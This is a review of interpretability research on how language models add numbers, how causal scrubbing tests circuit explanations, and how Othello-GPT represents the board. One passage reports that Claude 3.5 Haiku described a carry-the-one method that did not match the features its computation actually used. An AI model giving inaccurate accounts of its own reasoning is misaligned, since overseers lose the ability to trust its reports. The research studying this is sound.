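To connect the digit groups with the rules, the researchers inspected the 20 best neurons in each group and layer. A neuron that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. This fits, since the last digit determines whether a number is even and the first digit determines which hundred it is in. But single digits cannot account for all the rules. Whether a number is divisible by 8 depends on its last three digits together, and its remainder after division by 3 or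 7 depends on all of them. The researchers describe the comparison as small and qualitative, and it does not explain the neurons for such remainders.

How a model splits numbers into tokens changes its task. Google's Gemma 2 reads and writes one digit at a time, so its first step only has to produce the first digit of the answer. In this model, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of neurons for the hundreds digit, a smaller and shorter-lived group for the tens, and none for the units.

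### Symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues used a single form of question. Several teams have since studied whether the same neurons handle "3 + 4", "three plus four" and a word problem about apples, which matters for how general the rules are.

Stolfo and colleagues had already compared numerals with number words in GPT-J. For each, they ranked the 4,096 entries of one MLP block's output by their effect on the answer. The top 400 for numerals and the top 400 for words had half their entries in common, but only 22 to 23 percent were also in the top 400 for a task that involves copying a number from the prompt. Two random rankings would share about 10 percent. So GPT-J uses much of the same machinery for numerals and words, and the shared part is more than a general mechanism for producing numbers.

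The calculation also happens at a similar point in the model for several kinds of sum. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) stopped Llama-3-8B from passing information between tokens for roughly the first 15 layers. They then let the last token receive information from the others only in layers 15 and 16, after which it had to produce the answer without further access to them. On sums of three numbers, the restricted model correctly answered 99.5 percent of the cases that the full model got right. Layers 15 and 16 are also where Nikankin and colleagues found the heads that copy the two numbers. So the model doesn't need to add the first two numbers before it reaches the third, as a person might. The restricted model did less well on sums of two numbers, at 85 percent, and on products, at 71 percent.

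Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, examined the rule neurons in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote each calculation as an equation, as Python code and as a word problem. The form made a large difference to accuracy. The smallest model solved 21 percent of multiplications when they were written as equations, 48 percent as word problems and 73 percent as code.

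The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each form. The three rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less when the comparison included lower-ranked ones. Removing only the shared neurons hurt performance on all three forms, while removing random neurons had little effect. Keeping the shared neurons and replacing the activations of the others in the later layers with their averages was enough for high faithfulness, again measured by the ratio of logits. This was easiest for addition and subtraction.

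They also took calculations that the 8-billion-parameter model got right in one form but wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons' activations per layer corrected more than 97 percent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 percent of the multiplications. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in the same circuit rather than from different circuits.

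That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows. Both runs used the same two numbers, so the neurons in the successful run already carried the right answer, and copying their activations may simply have copied it. The experiment does show that the neurons write the answer in a form that works after any of the three kinds of question, but not that the failed run would have computed it the same way. If the same neurons have the wrong activations, the cause must lie in what they received from earlier layers, which may well work differently for code and for stories. Naganna and colleagues note that the restricted model of Mamidanna and colleagues failed on word problems and code, which also suggests such a difference.

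The rules also carried over less well than the neurons did. On average, 30.6 percent of the shared neurons in the 8-billion model that had a rule kept the same types of rule in all three forms. The figure was 54 percent for addition and 20 percent for multiplication, well above the 5 and 2 percent that random labels would give, and most of the other neurons kept some of their rule types. But if a neuron implements one fixed rule, its label shouldn't depend on whether the question is an equation or a line of code. Some of the changes may come from neurons close to the 60 percent threshold. Only 594 of the 784 shared neurons for addition and 424 of the 768 for division received any label. Both shares are lower than the 91 percent that Nikankin and colleagues reported for their larger sets.

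*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that are also active when the model works out what hour, month or weekday it will be after a given time. Setting them to zero lowers accuracy on the month questions. The neurons group by period, as in Zhou and colleagues' account. Two with a period of 100 matter only for ordinary addition, presumably because sums of months and weekdays rarely get that large.

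## Fitting geometric models: the case for a cleaner addition algorithm in language models

Nikankin and colleagues started from neurons and arrived at a long list of rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark later gave a tidier and much shorter description, based on the vectors a model uses to represent numbers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, published in February 2025, they argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B place numbers on a helix and add them with the Clock algorithm.

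### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers up to 360 and recorded the residual stream after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these vectors showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For the numbers up to 99, the direction along which the vectors varied most also followed the size of the number in nearly a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which the height gives the size of a number and the position around the centre gives its remainder. Their formula has four circles that share one line:

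helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

The list in brackets has nine entries, and the matrix C has one column for each. Each column is a direction in the residual stream. The researchers included the period of 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten. The Fourier transform is not a robust way to find the periods, since the wave of period 2 disappeared when they analysed 361 numbers instead of 360.

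To add, the Clock algorithm adds the two numbers' angles on every circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total angle | Sums at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 and 195 |

The line separates 95 from 195, and in exact arithmetic it alone would be enough for addition, but neighbouring numbers lie close together on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors with an R² of 0.997, then added numbers by adding positions along it. This gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of the sums up to 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80 percent right. Neighbouring numbers are far apart on the small circles, which makes the representation more tolerant of noise.

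### Patching in the fitted helix

A formula can fit a model's vectors well even if the model makes no use of the pattern. The researchers therefore tested the helix by activation patching:

1. Fit the matrix C to the vectors at the first number's position, after reducing them to their 100 leading principal components.
2. Run the model on a sum it gets right, such as 36 + 59, and on another with a different first number, such as 12 + 59.
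3. In the run on 12 + 59, replace the vector for 12 with the fitted helix point for 36.
4. Measure how much the logit of 95 rises.

They averaged the rise over 100 pairs of sums and compared the helix with alternatives. One was the model's actual vector for 36, which sets the standard. The others were its nine leading principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. At the layer where each worked best, the alternatives had the following effects, as percentages of the effect of the actual vector:

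| Task | Helix | Circles only | Polynomial | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 37% | 74% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 39% | 83% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 62% | 85% |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 113% | 114% | 90% | 102% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 44% | 71% |

On addition, the polynomial did far worse than the helix despite having as many terms, so flexibility alone does not explain the helix's success. Leaving out the line reduced performance only slightly, so most of that success comes from the circles. On division, multiplication and the equation, the principal components did better than the helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may represent numbers with additional structure that these tasks use.

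The controls for addition supported the helix model. A helix fitted to 80 percent of the numbers also worked on the remaining 20 percent. When the researchers shuffled the numbers before fitting, patching in the resulting fit had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream reduced performance about as much as removing the whole vector.

### From two helices to one

At the last position, where GPT-J produces its answer, the vectors also fit a helix for the sum a + b. At some layers, this nine-term helix worked better in the patching test than the 27 leading principal components. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 turn them into the helix for a + b, and the blocks in layers 19 to 27 convert that into logits.

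Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads produced 84 percent of the effect of all of them. Eleven of the 20 copy the two numbers, five write the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both. Eleven MLP blocks produced 95 percent of the effect of all 28.

The researchers also examined single neurons. They selected 4,587, about 1 percent of the total, and replaced the rest with their average activations. The model still answered 80 percent of the prompts correctly. They then described each neuron's input (the number it receives before its activation function) by one formula:

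input = a straight line in a, b and a + b, plus waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 in each of a, b and a + b

Substituting these formulas for the neurons' real inputs gave about 75 percent of the performance that the real inputs gave. The fitted waves are mostly in a and b up to layer 18 and mostly in a + b from layer 19, which matches the proposed order of steps.

The formula has the same form for every neuron, so it is tidier than a list of rules, but it needs 27 fitted numbers per neuron, or about 124,000 for 4,587 neurons. In the modular addition networks, a neuron's input phases determine its output phase, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found no such relation in these neurons. Neurons that receive a wave of one period often raise answers at the same period, but the pattern of answers a neuron raises is too complicated for simple waves to describe.

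Kantamneni and Tegmark also could not isolate the part of GPT-J that computes the products needed to add angles, such as cos(wa) · cos(wb). They suspect that the neurons use the trigonometric identities of the Clock. But neurons in a Pizza network receive the same kind of input that they describe for layers 14 to 18, waves in a added to waves in b. The evidence shows that GPT-J represents the two numbers, and later their sum, on circles, but not which of the two known procedures, if either, it uses to compute the sum. The researchers allow that the Clock may be one method among several.

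The account fits the other models less closely. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix of the sum accounted for less of the effect at the last position. Its MLP neurons have a more complicated design, and the important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in the closely related Llama3-8B looked different from those in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

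### What wrong answers reveal about GPT-J

GPT-J got 19.5 percent of the two-digit sums wrong. More than half of the wrong answers were numbers, and of these, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high. A failure to carry would explain answers that are 10 too low, but these errors were not more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is when a carry is needed.

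Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute the model's errors to the later layers, which turn the helix into logits. The final logits usually have a strong wave of period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the right answer also score well. The logits tend to fall as the numbers get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low are more common than answers that are too high. This explanation requires only that the model produces the whole answer at once. Such a model has no separate carry step that could fail, because the position on the large circle already includes the carry.

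### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A month later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes the model, trained a substitute for its MLP neurons. The substitute has 30 million artificial neurons called features. Many features respond to something people can name, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer, then tested parts of the graph by changing the features in the original model.

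For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

- *Rough size:* a feature for adding something near 57 leads to one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which leads to one for sums near 92.
- *Last digit:* a feature for adding a number that ends in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which leads to one for sums that end in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The next closest, 85, is 7 away, so the rough path can be wrong by several units without affecting the answer. Neither path carries a ten. The tens digits, 3 and 5, add up to 8, but the answer has a 9 in the tens place because the size estimate includes the extra ten.

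When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Yet the graph they drew for the answer in that conversation had the same features as before. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, and learns to do sums separately. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the method.

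The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 is also active outside explicit arithmetic problems. For example, it is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, at the point where the model predicts the year. The journal's volumes count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This specific change is strong evidence that the model uses the feature for addition.

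The evidence for the whole graph is weaker. The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. Training the substitute also keeps most of its features inactive on any one prompt, which could cut a smooth pattern into separate on/off pieces. The original neurons may therefore not form a table, even if a feature looks like an entry in one.

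### Carrying as a continuous quantity

A model that writes a sum one digit at a time, from the left, needs the carry from the digits on the right before it has written them. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, adds three ten-digit numbers.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digits add up to 5. The remaining digits give 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds. The carry is the whole part, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 6. Wen and colleagues call 1.51 the carry potential, and propose that the model estimates it with some random error and then rounds the estimate down. When the true value is 1.51, the error must be about 0.5 to change the carry, but when it is 1.02, a small underestimate is enough.

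As the proposed rounding predicts, the model made mistakes mostly when the potential was close to a whole number and seldom when it was halfway between two. A curve based on that rounding explained 80 percent of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors, with a typical error of about 0.05 in estimating the potential. With that typical error, the model would get the carry wrong about 2 percent of the time when the true potential is 1.1 and about 34 percent when it is 1.02.

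Probes on the last layer could read the sum of the digits in the current column (ignoring tens) with 98.6 percent accuracy, and the incoming carry with 96.8 percent. The researchers combined a probe for the column with one for the carry potential to recompute the answer's digits, and got 86.7 percent of them right. Most of the errors came from the carry, since using the true carry instead of the probe's estimate raised the figure to 96.0 percent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent.

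It is less clear that the model stores the carry potential as a separate quantity. In the last layer, the vectors for each raw column sum form a continuous strand along which the potential increases. But the last layer's vector directly determines the logits, so a vector between "4" and "5" may only mean that the model gives both digits similar scores. The researchers also pushed vectors from the average for answers of 4 towards the average for answers of 5, which raised the logit of 5. This result is almost certain in the last layer, although vectors near the boundary did switch with a smaller push, as predicted. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not located the circuit that does the arithmetic.

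The carry potential is the size of everything to the right of the current digit, so it resembles the rough-size path in Claude, with a carry that appears only when the model rounds. It differs from the circles of the helix account because 0 and 9 are far apart in Qwen's last layer but neighbours on a circle of period 10. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different stages of the calculation, but a circle found in one model's middle layers may not persist to the output.

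### One neuron, two readings

Suppose a neuron is most active when a sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would count it as a rule, that the result leaves 5 when divided by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it as a wave of period 10 that peaks at 5. The values that the two descriptions predict are:

| Last digit of the sum | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
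| Rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Wave with a threshold | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows the wave after subtracting 0.8, setting negative results to zero and multiplying by 5. A neuron with a threshold can therefore receive a wave and output something very close to a rule. Such a neuron looks like a wave before its activation function and a rule after it, so both teams can be right.

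The method that matched 91 percent of the neurons to rules cannot distinguish these cases because it depends only on which prompts activate a neuron most. About a tenth of sums end in 5, and in all three rows of the table these sums would activate the neuron most. The method would therefore match even a perfectly smooth wave to a rule, with an overlap of 100 percent.

Any rule about the last digit can be written exactly as a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2, plus a constant, so calling a neuron a sum of waves is a weak claim. A stronger claim, which could be false, is that the same few periods are enough for all the important neurons. The formula for GPT-J's neurons allows three of those five periods, and its 75 percent result is the best available measurement of how far the stronger claim holds.

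For parity, the readings can't be told apart, because a wave of period 2 has only two values at whole numbers, which is also what a rule about odd and even results predicts.

Plotting a neuron's activity over all pairs of numbers, with a on one axis and b on the other, is more informative. A rule about the sum gives sharp diagonal stripes, because pairs with the same sum, such as 36 + 59 and 37 + 58, lie on the same diagonal. A wave in a + b gives stripes with soft edges. A table entry like Claude's gives isolated dots, since it responds to 6 + 9 and not to 7 + 8. All the teams have plotted such grids, but for different models, and Anthropic's show features of the substitute model rather than neurons.

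### Neurons that multiply

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, is the best attempt so far to join the two accounts. They studied layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, using distributed alignment search to find the directions that carry the answer at the last position. They then selected the 28 neurons whose output weights overlap most with those directions. Zeroing these neurons, about 0.2 percent of the layer, lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 percent. Zeroing all the layer's other neurons lowered it only to 86 percent.

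Neurons with the same period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100) write to the plane that contains the circle with that period, and their outputs add up to a vector pointing to the correct position on the circle. This links the wave a neuron responds to with the wave it writes, a connection that was missing for GPT-J.

Llama's design also offers a way to do the multiplication. Each of its neurons computes two numbers, a gate and a value, and multiplies them. In the ideal case, where the gate reads a wave in a and the value reads a wave in b, the product is:

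cos(wa + φ) · cos(wb + ψ) = ½ cos(w(a + b) + φ + ψ) + ½ cos(w(a − b) + φ − ψ)

Multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b gives a wave in a + b, which the Clock needs, and a wave in a − b, which has to cancel between neurons. When the question is about hours, months or weekdays, about 17 of the 28 neurons have a gate that depends on one number and a value that depends on the other. In one of them, the gate responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the value responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. On its own, this neuron is an entry in an addition table, but together with the others of period 5, it helps to place a point on a circle. In ordinary sums, however, all 28 neurons mix both numbers in both the gate and the value, so the simple multiplication does not describe them directly.

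Feucht and colleagues also showed that Llama represents the sum as an intermediate value. When they copied the relevant directions from 6 + 8 into a question about months, Llama answered February, the month that corresponds to 14. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, produced 14, and sometimes 114, as one would expect if the size of the number were partly missing.

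However, the circles alone do not control the answer. To change a sum by turning the circles to another number, the researchers had to make them ten times their natural size. They discuss this enlargement in the paper. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers published by Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the team works, they call their explanation compelling but incomplete. Later layers probably read the sum from other directions as well.

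An experiment by some of the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions about months. The training only moved the model's internal vectors for the starting month and the number of months to add closer to perfect circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20, and did not score its answers. Accuracy on questions reaching up to 95 months ahead rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, compared with 71.9 percent after ordinary training on the right answers.

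A further test undercut this apparent support for the circles. The researchers patched the improved circles from the trained model into the original one. Accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent, and patching a random set of directions of the same size had as little effect. Patching the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. So the improvement came mainly from something else that changed when the model was trained towards cleaner circles. One possible reason is that the original model's inputs were not what limited its accuracy. Feucht and colleagues had found that when Llama answered wrongly, it had often computed the right sum but failed to convert it to a month.

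### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description, though some is about facts. The rules describe when a neuron fires, and the waves describe what it receives and writes.

Waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 can only combine into waves whose period is 100 divided by a whole number, which rules out a period of 8. The closest possible periods are about 7.7 and 8.3, and after 100 steps those waves are half a cycle out of step with a wave of period 8. Yet Nikankin and colleagues labelled a subtraction neuron in Llama3-8B as responding to multiples of 8, and it raised the logits of multiples of 16. Feucht and colleagues looked for every period up to 150 in the sums at layer 18 and reliably found only the six base-ten ones. Either some neurons get remainders such as those modulo 8 from a representation the helix leaves out, or the labels are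 partly chance matches.

Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of rules, but the month experiments show that Llama holds the sum as an intermediate value and converts it later, which takes at least two stages. A bag of rules could still describe the conversion, the step where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that simple waves fail.

GPT-J loses about a quarter of its performance when the helix formula replaces its neurons' inputs. The formula works less well for Llama's sums, and plain principal components did better than it on multiplication and division. The rules cover four operations but do not explain how a neuron detects what its rule describes.

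Both teams studied GPT-J, so their descriptions can be compared directly. A fair test would be to replace each neuron's activation first with the value its rule predicts, then with the value its waves predict, and count the model's right answers each time. Both descriptions would cover the same neurons, have the same number of fitted parameters, and be tested on sums that neither was fitted to. Kantamneni and Tegmark have done roughly half of this.

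## Testing written-down hypotheses: induction heads and Othello-playing models

The accounts of arithmetic still lack a test that swaps activations that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) proposed a general procedure for such tests. The researcher writes the explanation as a graph, swaps every activation that should be interchangeable according to the graph, and measures how much of the network's performance survives. The team tried it on induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict that whichever token followed it will come next. Under the usual short account of these heads, the swaps preserved 35 percent of what the heads contribute.

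### Turning an explanation into swaps

A causal scrubbing hypothesis has three parts. The first is a graph of the network's computation, in which each node is a step and each arrow carries a result from one step to another that uses it. The second is a smaller graph of the explanation, and the third is a list matching each node of the explanation to a node of the network. Leaving a network node or arrow out of the list amounts to claiming that the omitted part does not matter.

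Redwood Research illustrates this with a made-up network that reads three numbers. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second number in the same way, and part D checks whether at least one of them passed. The third number and a further part, C, are irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows two kinds of swap:

- *Equivalent activations:* A's activation can come from the input (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both cases.
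- *Irrelevant activations:* C's activation can come from any input. The second and third numbers that A receives can also come from any input.

The procedure starts at the output, works back to the input and makes all the allowed swaps at once, choosing the replacement inputs at random. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before. If A uses the third number, contrary to the hypothesis, the swaps scramble that number and the loss rises.

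Replacing an irrelevant part with zero or its average would test the slightly different claim that the network can do without the part. An activation from another input is a value the network really produces, and the swap removes only its connection to the right answer.

The team's first test was on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They claimed that three attention heads matter, with two checking that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, and the third checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. They also specified how each check works. The hypothesis recovered 88 percent of the performance with the details of the first two heads' check, 84 percent with those of the third head's check, and 72 percent with both. Recovery can fall as details are added because a more detailed hypothesis allows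 more swaps, which gives it more ways to fail.

### The simple account of induction heads

For induction heads, the team used a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, they use a text that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later breaks off at "Mrs. Durs". The model splits the name into three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley". The standard account of how it predicts "ley" is:

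1. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, copies information from each token to the next position. The position of the first "ley" now records that "urs" came before it.
2. At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer looks for a position that records "urs" as the previous token, and finds the first "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output, which raises its logit.

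Under this hypothesis, the induction head's queries come only from the embedding of the current token, its keys only from the previous-token head, and its values only from the embedding of the token it copies.

Two heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads. To measure their contribution, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from an unrelated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The score of a hypothesis is the share of this difference that it recovers:

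share recovered = (0.213 − loss after the swaps) / 0.053

The researchers used ordinary web text but scored only positions where the current token is one after which induction tends to help. They did not check whether induction gives the right answer at each position. Scores can fall below zero or exceed 100 percent.

They tested the simple account and then five refinements. The shares recovered, in percent, were:

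| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| 1. All first-layer heads contribute, with attention from another text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| 2. Queries and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| 3. Several first-layer heads run unchanged | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| 4. Heads that attend to repeats count as attending to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
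| 5. The previous-token head has listed exceptions | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In each row, the score for all three inputs together is within two points of the product of the separate scores. For the simple account, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36. The errors seem to compound, so an account that is mostly right about each input can still miss most of what the heads do.

### What the refinements added

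The first refinement accounts for first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token. These heads change the token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads seem to use the changed version as well as the original. The second refinement lets the induction heads compare more than one token. In the example, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier text, which is better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

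Some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. Since all the copies have the same embedding, the output is the same as if the head had attended only to the current one. But the attention weights depend on where the copies are, so using weights from another text gives the wrong output. The third refinement avoids this by leaving these heads and the previous-token head alone. It has the highest score but explains less, because it leaves out how these heads work. The fourth is more specific, treating the heads as if they attended only to the current token, and scores five points lower.

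The fifth hypothesis deals with the previous-token head, which does not always attend to the previous token. After "a" or "an" it looks two tokens back, and at a full stop it often attends more than usual to the full stop itself. The model splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head tends to skip both. The researchers listed such cases as atypical and allowed swaps only between two typical positions or two atypical ones. They call the hypothesis clearly somewhat wrong, because the atypical cases also differ from one another.

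The final account keeps the route through the previous-token head, which on its own recovered 79 percent for the keys. But it adds several other heads, a longer match and a list of exceptions, so it is messier than the first account by two of the three tests. The model had only 16 attention heads. Some of the Anthropic researchers who had described induction heads were not surprised by the low first score, and their guesses were roughly right when the Redwood team asked them to predict it.

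### How far to trust the score

A few months later, one of the Redwood researchers wrote in a comment, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 percent would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct, but 50 percent could mean either that it missed some details or that it was useless. The researcher suggested judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. A later comment attributes the team's decision to give up interpretability research partly to the poor scores, and expresses doubt that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy.

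The test is too strict in some ways. It allows a swap only if the explanation gives exactly the same value for both inputs, so it handles continuous quantities badly. For example, if a part is hypothesized to store the rough size of a number, swapping in the activation for a number of nearly the same size should be harmless, but the test does not allow it.

The test can also be too lenient. Suppose a network has a rule and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule where it does not apply. Where the rule does apply, the second mechanism only hurts performance, so an explanation that omits it can score well, or even better than it should. Redwood Research suggests letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would lower its score most. The compact proofs for permutation networks are stricter, because a false explanation cannot push the guaranteed accuracy above the network's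 true accuracy.

Tidy explanations sometimes pass the test. A researcher reported in a comment that the explanation of modular addition held up quite well under a hand-written version of it. Geiger et al. (2025) use causal abstraction as a common framework for describing causal scrubbing, activation patching and distributed alignment search.

### Induction heads beyond the two-layer model

Induction heads attracted attention because they might explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. Redwood Research recounts that the Anthropic team offered six lines of evidence for its account. In one experiment, removing the heads made in-context learning worse. That shows that the heads matter, but not how they work, and the two-layer results are a reason not to assume that the simple account holds for larger models.

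Later work suggests that several heads carry out induction together. *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* (2024) describes transformers trained on artificial data, where several induction heads made different contributions that added up. To find out why the heads appear suddenly during training, the researchers held chosen activations fixed while the network trained, and identified three smaller circuits that must interact before an induction head forms. In the language models Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL, signs of induction emerge gradually over the middle layers, which also suggests that more than one pair of heads is involved.

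In such models, ablation can also understate what an induction head does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe how a later attention layer appears to take over when they remove an earlier one, much as backup heads do.

### A network that learns Othello from lists of moves

Researchers studying Othello-playing networks first asked what the networks represent, and only later how they compute those representations. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

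Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input is a list of moves, each written as one of 60 arbitrary symbols for the playable squares. The researchers did not give it the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. They also trained a network on a set of games that excluded those opening at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on sequences it had never seen was 0.02 percent, so memorized games can't explain the result.

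To find out whether the network keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time at the best layer, so they concluded that the network represents the board non-linearly.

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computation of its own, so it might be working out the board from information about the moves, as the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Li and colleagues had a partial check on this. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about 25 percent of the time, hardly better than a linear probe. The probe therefore probably can't work out the board from just any trace of the moves, although a trained network could represent them in a form that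 is easier to use.

Their better evidence comes from editing the board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour, and let the network continue. They then compared its top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board, taking the top six if six moves were legal. The network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves it missed and illegal moves it predicted, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it.

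### Mine and yours

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, instead of "black" and "white". A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6 percent accuracy on the same network, compared with 98.7 percent for the best non-linear probe for black and white.

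Whether a linear probe works can depend on whether discs are labelled by colour or as mine and yours. Let m be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. A disc is black when m · t = 1. Suppose a weighted sum αm + βt + γ were positive for black discs and negative for white ones. It would be positive for (m, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and adding these two cases gives γ > 0. It would be negative for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives γ < 0. No such sum exists, so a linear probe can't identify black discs from m and t, even if both are perfectly readable. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product m · t.

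The new labels also made editing simpler. Instead of adjusting the activations step by step, Nanda and colleagues added one vector at each layer, pointing in the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". The average errors per position were:

| Edit | No intervention | Step-by-step edit with the non-linear probe | Adding the linear probe's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
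| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

So the second account of the network was simpler than the first. Because the representation was linear, the researchers could also study which heads and neurons contribute to how the network represents a particular square.

In the Othello-playing model, attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have been played, and a square is empty if nobody has played there. After that layer's attention step, a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9 percent accuracy. Some of these heads attend only to the player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, as one would expect if the network works with "mine" and "yours".

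Nanda and colleagues also found directions for the discs that the latest move had turned over. A person could track the board one move at a time, turning over the discs that each new move traps. Othello-GPT can't do this for a whole game, because each step needs the result of the one before, and a game has up to 60 moves while the network has only eight layers. The network therefore has to work out the current board largely in parallel, and the researchers did not explain how.

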